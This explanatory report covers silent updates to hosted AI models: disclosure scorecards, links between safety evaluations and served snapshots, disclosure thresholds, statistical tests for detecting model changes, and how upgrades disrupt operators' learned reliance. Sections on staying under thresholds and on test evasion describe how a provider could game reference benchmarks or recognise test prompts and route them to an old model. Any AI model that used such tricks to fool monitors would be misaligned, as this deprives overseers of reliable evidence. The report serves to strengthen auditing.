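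Providers change these components often, so the log would be long. Ferrario and Hatherley reject disclosing every change to users for this reason, but a log, unlike a notice, wouldn't be sent to users. Most people would never open it, while a developer trying to explain a strange result could look up what had changed that week. A provider could therefore keep a complete log and send notices only about changes that pass a threshold. The need to hide safeguards from people who probe them is only a weak reason to oppose a log, because an entry saying that a safety classifier changed on a certain date would reveal little about what the classifier blocks.

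Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to object that disclosure would be costly, expose them more to audits and reduce their flexibility. They reply that aircraft, medicines and medical devices already have rules on disclosing and reassessing changes. This shows that such duties can work in industries that keep innovating. It is weaker evidence of how much they would cost AI providers, because a hosted model can change many times a year.

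### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall scored 16 providers on how much they already disclose. Nine are companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The other seven are services that host models from several developers: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

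The Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about version names, changelogs, differences between chatbot and API, the retirement of old models, the traceability of safety evaluations, reproducibility, and support for outside monitoring. Four further questions apply only to hosts. One person did all the scoring from public documents and ordinary API access, and collected more than 270 pieces of evidence, each with a source, a date and a quoted passage. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores but didn't rescore the companies. When every company scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples.

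The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI came first with 23, followed by Cohere with 22, Anthropic with 20 and Google with 18. Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI each scored 15, AI21 scored 12 and Meta 8. The two questions about chatbots did not apply to Cohere, so its maximum was 35 and its percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's. Six of the seven hosts scored 3 out of 4, and Fireworks AI scored 2.

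A total of this kind can give a provider the same credit for quite different things, such as publishing a machine-readable changelog and letting outsiders test its models. The answers to individual questions are more informative.

| What an outsider can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Dated or otherwise versioned model identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of an identifier that always leads to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
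| Terms of service that permit outside benchmarking | 3 of 9 |
| A central list of the snapshots that aliases currently point to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to link the model being served to its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| A content policy tied to a model version | 0 of 9 |

The last row may not show a failing, since a company can reasonably apply the same rules to all its models. The row above it shows a more serious problem. Providers publish a great deal about the safety of their models, but outsiders can't confirm that any of it describes the model they are using. Chatbot users know even less, because none of the seven providers with a comparable chatbot discloses which snapshot runs it.

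The scores measure what companies disclose, so a low score is not evidence of misconduct. During the study, parts of Meta's API were open only to selected users or those on a waiting list, which limited what the researchers could check.

### Where the chain of custody breaks

Abraham and Bucknall call the missing link a chain of custody, the term courts use for the record showing that a piece of evidence is the same item the police collected. For a model, that record would connect a published safety evaluation to the exact system that answers a customer's request.

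GPT-5 is one of the best-documented models in the sample, but an auditor still can't match its public records to one another. OpenAI published a forty-page system card with safety scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, which are names for families of models that change over time. API customers can call dated snapshots, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI didn't specify in the card which snapshot it had tested, so an auditor who calls that snapshot can't tell whether the published scores apply to it. The auditor also can't determine which revision of OpenAI's usage policies governed the tested system, because the policies cover the whole service.

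If OpenAI added the missing date to the card, the auditor could match the name in the card to the name in the API, but would still have to trust OpenAI that both names refer to the same weights, system prompt and filters.

Anthropic is already close to that position. It stated in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it had run its evaluations on the final released snapshot, and it gives its models fixed identifiers. However, some results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it means some figures don't describe the model customers get. Customers also can't independently check the API's report of which model answered.

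If outsiders can't link an evaluation to the exact system being served, a provider can publish an accurate evaluation of one system and later serve a more capable one under the same name. Nothing in the evaluation would become false, because it never identified the system precisely enough.

A model's availability and numerical precision can also vary by host, so test results from one host may not hold on another. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but AWS Bedrock listed it for another 143 days. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b runs in a low-precision format on Together AI and at an undisclosed precision on Groq.

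### Identifying a model by its contents

The hosting service Replicate comes closest to solving the identification problem. It labels each deployment with a content hash, a short code calculated from its files. Changing a single character produces a different code, so two versions can't properly share a label. Older versions also remain available under their own hashes. According to Abraham and Bucknall, someone who tests a deployment and records its hash can later confirm that the service is still running a bit-for-bit identical copy.

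This shows that fixed identification is feasible in a commercial service, but customers still have to trust the host to some extent. A customer who only sends requests can't see the files on the host's computers or recalculate the hash, so a dishonest host could swap the files and keep displaying the old hash. Ruling that out would take an auditor with access to the servers, or hardware that reliably reports what it is running. A hash also covers only the files used to compute it, so the host can change a router or filter outside those files without changing the hash.

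Even so, hashes would make concealment riskier. A provider that leaves an upgrade out of its changelog can say it forgot or thought the change too small to mention, but one that displays the old hash for a new model has made a false statement that a single employee or auditor could expose. Providers also wouldn't have to reveal anything about how their models work.

### Permission to run tests

Outsiders who can't inspect a system's files can still test how it behaves, if the provider lets them. Six of the nine providers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere forbids it explicitly, even though it discloses the most by percentage. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to compete with them. Abraham and Bucknall think these clauses could plausibly extend to benchmarking, but the five companies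 might never object to an academic test.

In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and news reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Since OpenAI is a direct competitor, the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university. A cautious university lawyer might still advise against publishing results without permission.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. Ruling out commercial purposes could exclude many operators. A company that sells a medical product built on a hosted model has a commercial interest in testing that model, and also one of the best reasons to do so. A better condition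 would forbid using the results to build a competing model.

### Staying under the threshold

Thresholds give providers a reason to stay just below them. Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers might optimise for the reference tests while their systems drift in other respects. A provider that wanted to avoid a new evaluation could keep its scores steady on the listed benchmarks while improving the model at something those benchmarks don't cover. It could also run the tests at a lower reasoning effort than it uses for customers. If the rules depended on the type of update, it could describe a substantial upgrade as a minor performance improvement.

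Regulators could change the tests regularly, or let qualified outsiders use tests that the provider has never seen. Abraham and Bucknall think these measures would reduce gaming but not end it.

The scale used to measure a gain also affects whether it must be disclosed. Suppose a provider has to disclose any gain of more than 5%, and a model's accuracy rises from 90% to 94%. That is a relative gain of 4.4%, so the provider doesn't have to disclose it. But the error rate has fallen from 10% to 6%, a drop of 40%, and an operator who employs people to catch those errors would want to know. A threshold for systems that are already accurate should therefore cover changes in the error rate as well as in accuracy.

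### Ten small upgrades

A provider can also pass a threshold in small steps, without any intention to deceive. Suppose the rule again requires disclosure of gains above 5%, and the provider makes ten updates that each raise a score by 2%. If it compares each version only with the one before, it never has to disclose anything. But the gains compound to about 22% (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22), so a system that started at 50 points now scores about 61 without its operators having been told.

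The remedy is to compare each new version with the last one the provider disclosed. After two updates the gain is 4.0%, which is below the 5% threshold. After three it is 6.1%, so the provider has to disclose the third update, and later versions are compared with that one. The sixth and ninth updates also require disclosure. Operators get three notices instead of ten, and the undisclosed gain never exceeds 5%.

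Ferrario and Hatherley measure each update against the version first deployed, which also catches small changes that add up. But their starting point never moves. In their example of five updates, the third, fourth and fifth all require disclosure because they are far from the original, and the fifth would require it even if it were nearly identical to the fourth. Worse, if an update returned the system to its original behaviour, the formula would require no notice, although users would by then have adjusted to the versions in between. Moving the starting point to the new version after each disclosure solves both problems.

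US rules for medical devices take a similar approach. The Food and Drug Administration's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) is guidance on when a manufacturer needs a new clearance, called a 510(k), for altered software. According to National Law Review's *Letter to File or New 510(k)*, a manufacturer that has already made changes without a new submission still has to compare the next change with the original device. If it makes several changes at once, it should assess each one separately and their combined effect.

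Anthropic has used the same idea to decide when to test its models for catastrophic risks. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had comprehensively assessed. A new assessment was due if the model reached four times the earlier model's effective compute, a measure that combines training computation with improvements in method, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic counted months because it had no metric that could estimate the effect of those improvements more precisely.

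This remedy is limited because a provider can add up small gains only if it can measure them, and for some kinds of improvement even a leading developer could not. Assessing on a fixed schedule is a crude substitute, but it is hard to game as long as someone follows the schedule. In an earlier revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic had promised to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due. The forum discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* included the objection that a firm commitment to an assessment at least every six months would have been better.

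The current rule gives the company more discretion. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it publishes a risk analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Small steps still add up, because each new model is compared with those already covered by a public analysis, but the rule sets no numerical threshold. Anthropic also publishes a broader risk report every three to six months, which can cover changes that fell short of the trigger. These policies concern catastrophic risks and don't entitle operators to a notice, but the same combination of a threshold and a fixed schedule could also work for notifying operators.

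Measuring from the last disclosed version also conflicts with the best defence against gaming, which is for regulators to keep changing the tests. Once the tests change, the old version's scores are no longer comparable with the new version's. The provider then has to run the old version on the new tests, which means keeping it working long after customers have stopped using it.

A single point of comparison also doesn't suit every operator. A clinic that tested the system after the second of the ten updates approved a version that was already 4% better than the last one disclosed. A clinic that tested it at the start and missed the notices is relying on test results for a system that has since improved by 22%. Each notice should therefore give the total change since each of several earlier versions, so that operators can find the one they tested.

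The component log avoids the problem of small changes adding up, because a provider has to log every change to a listed component, however small. But Abraham and Bucknall list only components around the model, not its weights, so a series of small retrainings is subject only to the capability and drift thresholds, which small steps can evade. Adding the weights to the list, with a date and a content hash for each new set, would close most of this gap with little extra work. An operator would see ten entries in the log and could test the system again well before the gains reached 22%.

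## Whether operators or statistical tests notice an undisclosed upgrade

Operators would depend less on logs and notices if they could spot an upgrade themselves, either by noticing better answers in daily use or by running tests through an API. The evidence suggests that people don't reliably notice upgrades unaided. Statistical tests are much better at detecting that a system has changed, but the cheapest ones don't show whether it has become more capable.

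### An experiment with two face-recognition models

In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) studied software that helps people identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs. The user submits a portrait, the software returns a ranked list of similar faces, and the user picks out any that show the same person. They used two Microsoft models, one from 2017 and one from 2021. The older model scored 0.41 and the newer one 0.79 on average precision, which measures how near the top of the list a model puts the correct matches (1 is perfect). The newer model also returned shorter lists, averaging 20 faces instead of 378.

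The researchers recruited 252 people online and gave each eight trials. In each trial the software used one of the two models at random, and participants weren't told which. They rated the model's accuracy after every trial and, from the second trial on, judged whether the model was the same as in the previous trial. The screen showed the waiting time and number of results for the current and previous trials side by side, which is more help than most operators get.

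Over 1,764 comparisons, participants were right 48.87% of the time. They were slightly more likely to report a change when the model had not changed (61.62% of cases) than when it had (56.98%), so their answers were practically useless for detecting updates.

Neither the waiting time nor the number of results predicted participants' answers, although one model's lists were about 19 times as long as the other's. Participants relied on how accurate the model had seemed, which is a poor guide from one trial to the next because nearly every trial used a different photograph and some faces are harder to match than others.

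On average, participants rated the newer model higher than the older one, at 33.6 versus 18.3 on a scale from −100 to 100. A provider that collects ratings from thousands of users could therefore detect an improvement that no individual user could confidently identify.

The upgrade also affected results and behaviour. With the newer model, participants found 62.64% of the correct matches on their lists, up from 56.05%. About 81% of the matches they declared were right with either model. Mohanty and colleagues summarise this as no measurable improvement in performance, but the rise from 56% to 63% was statistically significant in their own test. That comparison also leaves out correct matches that a model failed to put on the list, so the full benefit was probably larger.

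Participants spent 16.7 seconds less on each search with the newer model and scrolled past 11.6 fewer faces. Their odds of declaring a match in any given comparison were 46% higher. Whether they believed the model had changed made almost no difference to these results. An unannounced upgrade can therefore make people more willing to accept a system's suggestions without knowing that anything has changed. In this study, the suggestions had improved, so the effect was mostly harmless.

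Online participants who have known a system for a few minutes may be worse at noticing an upgrade than a clinician who has used one for years. The second part of the study partly addresses this. Ten experienced users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying Civil War portraits, spent two weeks comparing the two models on ten photographs each. They could switch models with a button and knew which one was new, but not how it differed. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27, and using both for 19.

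They could not agree on what had changed. Some thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time. One suspected that the new model had started reading text on the photographs as well as comparing faces. Announcing only that a new version exists may therefore do little to help people use it well, which is a reason for notices to describe the change.

### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

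Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had much more experience with their system, and many kept detailed logs. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes the company made to the product in March and April 2026. The changes lowered its quality, though the models' weights stayed the same.

| Dates | What changed | What users got |
|---|---|---|
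| 4 March to 7 April | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Shorter waits, but weaker answers |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| 16 to 20 April | New instructions in the system prompt limited the text between tool calls to 25 words | Worse code, with a 3% drop on one test |

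Users noticed a problem within days of the first change, but nobody published a full explanation until 23 April. Anthropic began investigating in early March and at first struggled to distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its tests did not reproduce the problems, and neither did its employees' everyday use, partly because many employees ran a different build from the public one. Since each change affected different users at different times, the combined effect looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic took weeks to work out what had happened despite having full access to its own code, so an outside operator would have little chance of doing so.

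Anthropic explained the first change in a dialog box when users opened the program and listed it in the changelog, yet most users stayed on medium effort and many kept looking for a hidden cause. In mid-April, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) described people trading prompts and benchmark results to work out what had changed. Many suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power, which the company denied. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some customers felt "gaslit" because the company had first implied that nothing was wrong.

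The most detailed outside evidence came from logs. On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, published an analysis of 6,852 sessions, according to VentureBeat (2026). *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), which gives the same counts, reports that Claude Code made 6.6 file reads for every edit up to 12 February, 2.8 from then until 7 March, and 2.0 over the next two weeks. This ratio is a sensible measure because an agent that edits code without reading the surrounding code is more likely to break something.

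But the decline began in mid-February, before any of Anthropic's three changes. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, mentioned another change, made on 9 February, that let Opus 4.6 adapt how much it reasoned, which fits the timing better. The user also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to five, ten or more in March. The logs are good evidence that the tool behaved differently, but they can't separate the effects of these changes.

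The benchmark company BridgeMind announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its test, but the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier score came from 6 tasks and the later one from 30. On the tasks both runs shared, the score dropped by only about 2 points, which could easily be chance.

Anthropic said users' reports allowed it to find and fix the problems. But if it had quietly raised the default effort from medium to high, users would have seen longer waits and better code, and few would have searched thousands of session logs to find out why. Operators who run agents without supervision may miss both improvements and declines. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a Reddit user who said quality drops are obvious in interactive use, but "in automated pipelines they're silent until 3 tasks downstream."

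### Testing whether a model has changed

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which here is that the served model is unchanged. If that is true, the model should give each possible answer to a prompt with the same probability as before. The tester collects answers at two times and calculates the p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had not changed. If the p-value is below a limit chosen in advance, often 5%, the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

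An operator can't detect an undisclosed upgrade by comparing one old answer with one new answer, because an unchanged model can also answer the same request differently. Even with random word choice turned off, its calculations can vary slightly depending on the hardware and on which other requests the computer is handling.

Early attempts to track hosted language models repeated whole benchmarks. In the best-known study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran as written fell from 52% in March to 10% in June of that year. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that Chen's team compared explicitly different versions, although Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) cite the result in *Test Before You Deploy* as a change without any new version. The study is best read as an early demonstration of how much successive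 versions can differ, not as a case of a silent update. Repeating benchmarks was also expensive. DailyBench, a later project, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper method. Before a model picks a token, it assigns a probability to every token it knows. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities along with the answer. The method, log-probability tracking, sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records these numbers. After several repetitions in each period, the tester averages them for each token and calculates

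S = (1/n) × Σ |average before − average after|,

where the sum covers all n tokens that appeared in the responses. Suppose three tokens had averages of −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 before, and −0.8, −1.0 and −3.1 after. The differences are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so S is 0.2.

To find out whether an S of 0.2 is large, the tester pools all the responses, splits them at random into two groups, recalculates S, and repeats this many times. If the model has not changed, the before-and-after split is no different from a random one. If 1% of the random splits give an S of 0.2 or more, the p-value is 0.01.

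Log-probability tracking is very sensitive, because almost any change to the weights slightly shifts the probabilities of all tokens, even in the reply to a meaningless letter. Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models by training them a little further, deleting some weights or adding noise. They scored the method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher S to a comparison with an altered model than to one between identical models. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, a test based on 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and one that compared longer passages of text scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 with log-probability tracking, $332 with the algebra test and $146 with the passage test.

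They then monitored 189 real endpoints (models as served by particular companies) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Of these changes, 34 involved models whose weights anyone can download, which users might expect to be the most stable. They found no changes on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

Nobody has confirmed the 37 detected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer the researchers' questions, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. The AUC of 0.915 doesn't indicate how many of the changes are real, because it comes from models that the researchers altered themselves. However, they used a strict threshold to limit false alarms. An hourly test at the 5% level would produce about 438 false alarms a year on a single endpoint, so they counted a change only when S rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also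 exceeded a fixed minimum.

The method works only where the API returns log-probabilities. When the researchers checked OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned them. A provider can also hinder the method unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter.

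### Newer tests that need only text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), by several researchers from the same group, describes a test that does not need log-probabilities. It uses prompts for which a model's two most likely first tokens have almost exactly the same probability. At the lowest randomness setting, a model answers most prompts the same way every time, and a small change to its weights does not alter those answers. On the prompts used in the test, the answer varies between attempts, and even a tiny change to the weights can make the model always choose the same token. To find these prompts, a tester sends many random prompts three times each and keeps those that get differing answers.

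The researchers followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. One has a known explanation. On 29 January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected the name of a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion, and recorded this in its public changelog. The test detected the change from the model's answers alone. This is one of the few confirmed cases in which a test caught what was probably an upgrade under an unchanged name.

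Other new tests target relays, companies that resell access to other developers' models and could save money by substituting a cheaper one. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, so the frequency of each choice works as a fingerprint. *KBF* (2026) uses questions near the limits of a model's knowledge. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, check how probable the answers would be if they came from the advertised model. This requires some computation on the tester's own machine.

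| Test | Needs | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities from the API | AUC of 0.915 | $0.14 a year, hourly |
| Undecided prompts | Text only | AUC of 0.9 | $2.20 a year, hourly |
| Fixed choices | Text and a trusted reference | Over 99.5% correct decisions for each of four models examined closely | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit of 250 requests |
| Knowledge limits | Text and a trusted reference | Caught all 155 substitutions that would save a relay money, with no false alarm in 16 controls | Low |
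| API-TAIL | Text and local computation | Met its false-alarm limit on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints | Cents per audit |

These results aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different models and defined success differently. API-TAIL needed a few hundred requests to detect another model that supplied only 10% of the answers. This is its most useful result for detecting upgrades, because a provider that introduces a new version gradually may send it just that share of requests.

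An operator has a harder job than someone checking a relay, who can compare the relay's answers with those from the official service. An operator who suspects the official service itself has no such reference, so it has to save its own record when it approves the system. With the method of Miao and colleagues, that would take 5,000 requests and cost between $0.06 and $0.96 for the four models they priced.

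The tests also work better against providers that merely fail to announce a change than against those that actively hide one. A provider could hide a change by recognising the test prompts and sending them to the old model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier research that found tests of outputs alone unreliable against subtle substitutions. Recognising test prompts would take deliberate effort, however, and a provider caught doing it would find that much harder to justify than leaving a change out of the changelog.

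### Change without direction

None of these tests shows whether a model has become better or worse. The letter "x" has no correct continuation, and S measures the size of a shift but not its direction. A new graphics chip, a security fix and a large gain in medical knowledge could all trigger the same alarm. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't tell a substituted model from the original model with new tools, retrieval or other changes to the surrounding software.

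Some upgrades could also escape detection. If the provider describes a new search tool in the model's instructions, the longer input may shift the answer to a test prompt. But if the provider adds the tool only to requests that seem to need it, the input for a test prompt that asks the model to choose a colour won't change. Similarly, a router can start sending difficult questions to a stronger model while still sending easy ones to the same model as before. Testers using these methods are usually advised to turn reasoning off to save money, but they then won't detect a change to the provider's high-effort setting.

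A test can miss a change if it runs on the wrong endpoint. In the Claude Code case, all three changes were in the product and didn't affect the API, so even a perfect hourly test of the API would have detected no change throughout the six weeks of complaints.

To learn whether a new version is better or worse, an operator needs tasks with right and wrong answers. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving both versions the same tasks and looking only at those where one succeeds and the other fails. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. Suppose they disagree on 100 of 1,000 tasks, and the new version is right on 62 of those. A fair coin comes up heads 62 or more times in 100 only about 1% of the time, so the new version is very probably better, by an estimated 2.4 percentage points. Kübler and colleagues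 designed the method to catch models that get worse, but it detects improvements equally well. With large enough sets of tasks, it detected drops in accuracy of 0.3%.

### How many tasks a test needs

The number of tasks required depends mostly on the size of the improvement. Suppose the old version succeeds on 60% of an operator's tasks and the new one on 65%. The operator wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. If each version gets its own set of tasks, the number needed per version is

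(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The terms 0.60 × 0.40 and 0.65 × 0.35 measure how much individual results vary, and 0.05 is the gap between the versions.

Using the same tasks for both versions reduces the number, because some of the variation comes from the tasks and cancels out. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives 1,028 for this example if the two versions' results have a correlation of 0.30. An operator can make this comparison even after the old version is gone, as long as it kept the old version's result for every task and not just the total score.

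Either number is large for a small organisation. If an expert needs five minutes to grade an answer, 1,470 answers take more than 120 hours, and that covers only one version. Grading is much easier for operators when a computer can check the outputs, as with code.

Big upgrades are far easier to detect. By the same formula, detecting DeepSeek's July upgrade, which gained 21 points on command-line tasks, takes about 70 tasks per version. Detecting the company's October upgrade, which added about 6 points on one test, takes about 1,100. These figures apply only if the operator tests the kind of task that improved, so a hospital with 70 questions about drug doses would learn nothing about command-line skills.

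Gradual rollouts make an upgrade much harder to detect because they can shrink a 20-point gain to an average of 2 points. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from 62% takes about 9,300 tasks per version, more than 100 times as many as distinguishing 60% from 80%.

An operator doesn't know when an unannounced upgrade might happen, so it has to test repeatedly. Weekly tests at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms a year on a model that never changes. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but requires more tasks to detect the same upgrade. To run fewer tasks, the operator could run one of the fingerprint tests every day and the full set of tasks only when that test raises an alarm, which is roughly how Chauvin and colleagues see their method being used. This would still miss upgrades that don't change the fingerprint, and some providers' terms may restrict benchmarking.

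### Operators' own regression tests

Software companies have long used regression tests, which check that a new version still does what the old one did. Chishti and colleagues adapt them to hosted language models. The operator writes down what the system must do, groups the tests by what could go wrong, and sets up a compatibility gate, which holds back an update and triggers a review if any group falls below its limit. In their example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, produce correctly formatted data every time, and cause no security violations. An overall average could hide a failure in one of these areas behind gains in the others.

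The researchers tried this by hand with 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Results for password and database tasks were fairly stable from one model to another, but results for tasks that required structured data were not. One model wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python, and another wrapped its output in extra information that the operator's software would not expect. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which the researchers took as a sign of a silent change. It may have been chance, since they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another.

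Small sets of tests can't support strict limits. A system with a true success rate of 90% will pass 20 tests in a row about 12% of the time. To show at the 5% level that a success rate is above 95%, an operator needs 59 passes with no failures.

A gate can block an update only if the operator controls when the update takes effect. An operator that uses a snapshot can test the next one and keep the current one if the results are bad. With an alias, the provider has already switched the model by the time the tests run, so the gate can only alert the operator to bad results. The operator can then rewrite its prompts, add human checks or move to a fallback model, ideally one it has already tested.

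Regression tests also miss upgrades, because they only check that scores stay above a minimum. If the pass rate on database tasks rises from 96% to 99%, the system still passes and nobody is alerted. That is fine for many operators, but one that relies on a system's limits needs some tests that it expects the system to fail, and an alarm if the system starts to pass them. The school that approved a homework assistant because it could not write essays could ask it for ten essays every week, which would be enough to reveal a change of that size, and have a teacher glance at the results. However, the school can do this only for abilities it has thought of, and an upgrade may bring others that it had no reason to test.

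## Whether a more capable system can leave its operator worse off

Many operators check a system's output where they expect mistakes and accept the rest. An upgrade that removes many mistakes but adds a few new ones can therefore harm these operators if the new mistakes appear in output they don't check.

### How operators learn where a system fails

Operators learn a system's weak points mostly from experience. A doctor who has seen a diagnostic program misdiagnose several elderly patients will start to double-check its advice on the elderly. Researchers call an operator's expectations about how a system will behave a mental model.

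People tend to start with high trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which reliance on a language model's advice was 83% on the first trial. Feedback about errors lowered reliance, but not always by much. In another experiment, after participants learned that the model had argued for a false answer four times in a row, it still had a 61% success rate in persuading those who were unsure of their own answer.

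Expectations also change slowly. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people learned whether an AI was right in each of 30 trials, and after each one estimated how likely it was to be right in future. They left their estimate unchanged 67.3% of the time. They may sometimes have changed their minds slightly without changing their estimate, and they were more likely to change it when the outcome surprised them. Still, an operator whose system starts failing on a new kind of case will probably go on trusting it there for a while, and may get no feedback at all if they never check those cases.

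### Measuring compatibility

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, proposed a way to measure how far an update preserves what users have learned. The compatibility of a new version h₂ with an old version h₁ is

C(h₁, h₂) = Σ A(x, h₁(x)) · A(x, h₂(x)) / Σ A(x, h₁(x)),

where the sums cover all cases x, and A is 1 if a version's recommendation is right and 0 if it is wrong. The top line counts the cases both versions get right, and the bottom line counts those the old version gets right. Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases, and the new one is right on 72 of those 80 and on all of the other 20. Accuracy rises from 80% to 92%, but compatibility is only 0.9, because the new version fails on eight cases that used to be safe.

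Ordinary training does nothing to keep compatibility high. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, using 200 examples for the old version of each and 5,000 for the new one. Compatibility between the versions ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest figure came from a simple model of hospital deaths, whose new version got wrong 60% of the cases the old one had got right.

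That model's score for ranking patients by risk rose from 0.68 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a better ranking doesn't guarantee more correct decisions. If compatibility is 0.40, the new version can match the old one's accuracy only if the old one was right in at most 62.5% of cases. The low compatibility may therefore partly reflect fewer correct decisions overall by the new version.

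### An experiment with 150 decisions

Bansal and colleagues tested how incompatible updates affect people by hiring online workers to play a game with an AI assistant. In each of 150 rounds, the assistant judged whether an object was defective. The worker could accept its judgement, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or have the answer computed reliably and earn nothing.

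Marvin was right 80% of the time and failed on objects with particular visible features, such as blue squares. Workers saw the result of every round, so they could learn when not to trust it. After 75 rounds the researchers raised its accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the new version failed only on some of the objects the old version got wrong, such as small blue squares. For others, it failed on objects the old version had judged correctly.

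Workers who got the compatible update did better than those who got no update, but workers whose updated assistant failed in new places did worse, even though it was more accurate than the old one.

The game's payoffs show why. Suppose a worker faces 100 objects and knows exactly which 20 the old version gets wrong. She accepts the other 80 judgements and earns $3.20. If the new version fails on 15 of those 80 and she doesn't adapt, she gains $2.60 and loses $2.40, which leaves her with 20 cents. She would now earn $1.00 by accepting every judgement, so relying on her experience with the old version leaves her worse off.

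The damage in the experiment was temporary because workers learned the new pattern. But they got feedback within seconds. A doctor may wait weeks to find out that a prediction was wrong, and an employer who rejects a good applicant on a system's advice may never find out. On the other hand, workers in the game had no expertise to draw on, while a doctor can sometimes see that a recommendation is wrong without knowing anything about the system that made it.

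### One thousand patients

Bansal and colleagues also describe a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will return to hospital. She has learned to trust it on elderly patients, but an update that raises its accuracy from 95% to 98% makes it fail on some of them.

Suppose she has 1,000 patients. The old model errs on 50, all in a group she always checks, so she catches every error. The new model errs on 20, all in groups where she trusts it. Accuracy rises from 95% to 98%, but uncaught errors rise from 0 to 20. The table compares her with two colleagues who know nothing about the model's weak points, assuming that checking a case always catches the error if there is one.

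| What the doctor checks | Uncaught errors, old model | Uncaught errors, new model |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 patients on whom the old model errs | 0 | 20 |
| 50 patients chosen at random | 47.5 on average | 19 on average |
| Nobody | 50 | 20 |

The upgrade helps both colleagues and harms only the doctor who supervised the system well. How much it harms her depends on how good her checks were. If she had caught only 30 of the 50 old errors, the upgrade would have left her total unchanged.

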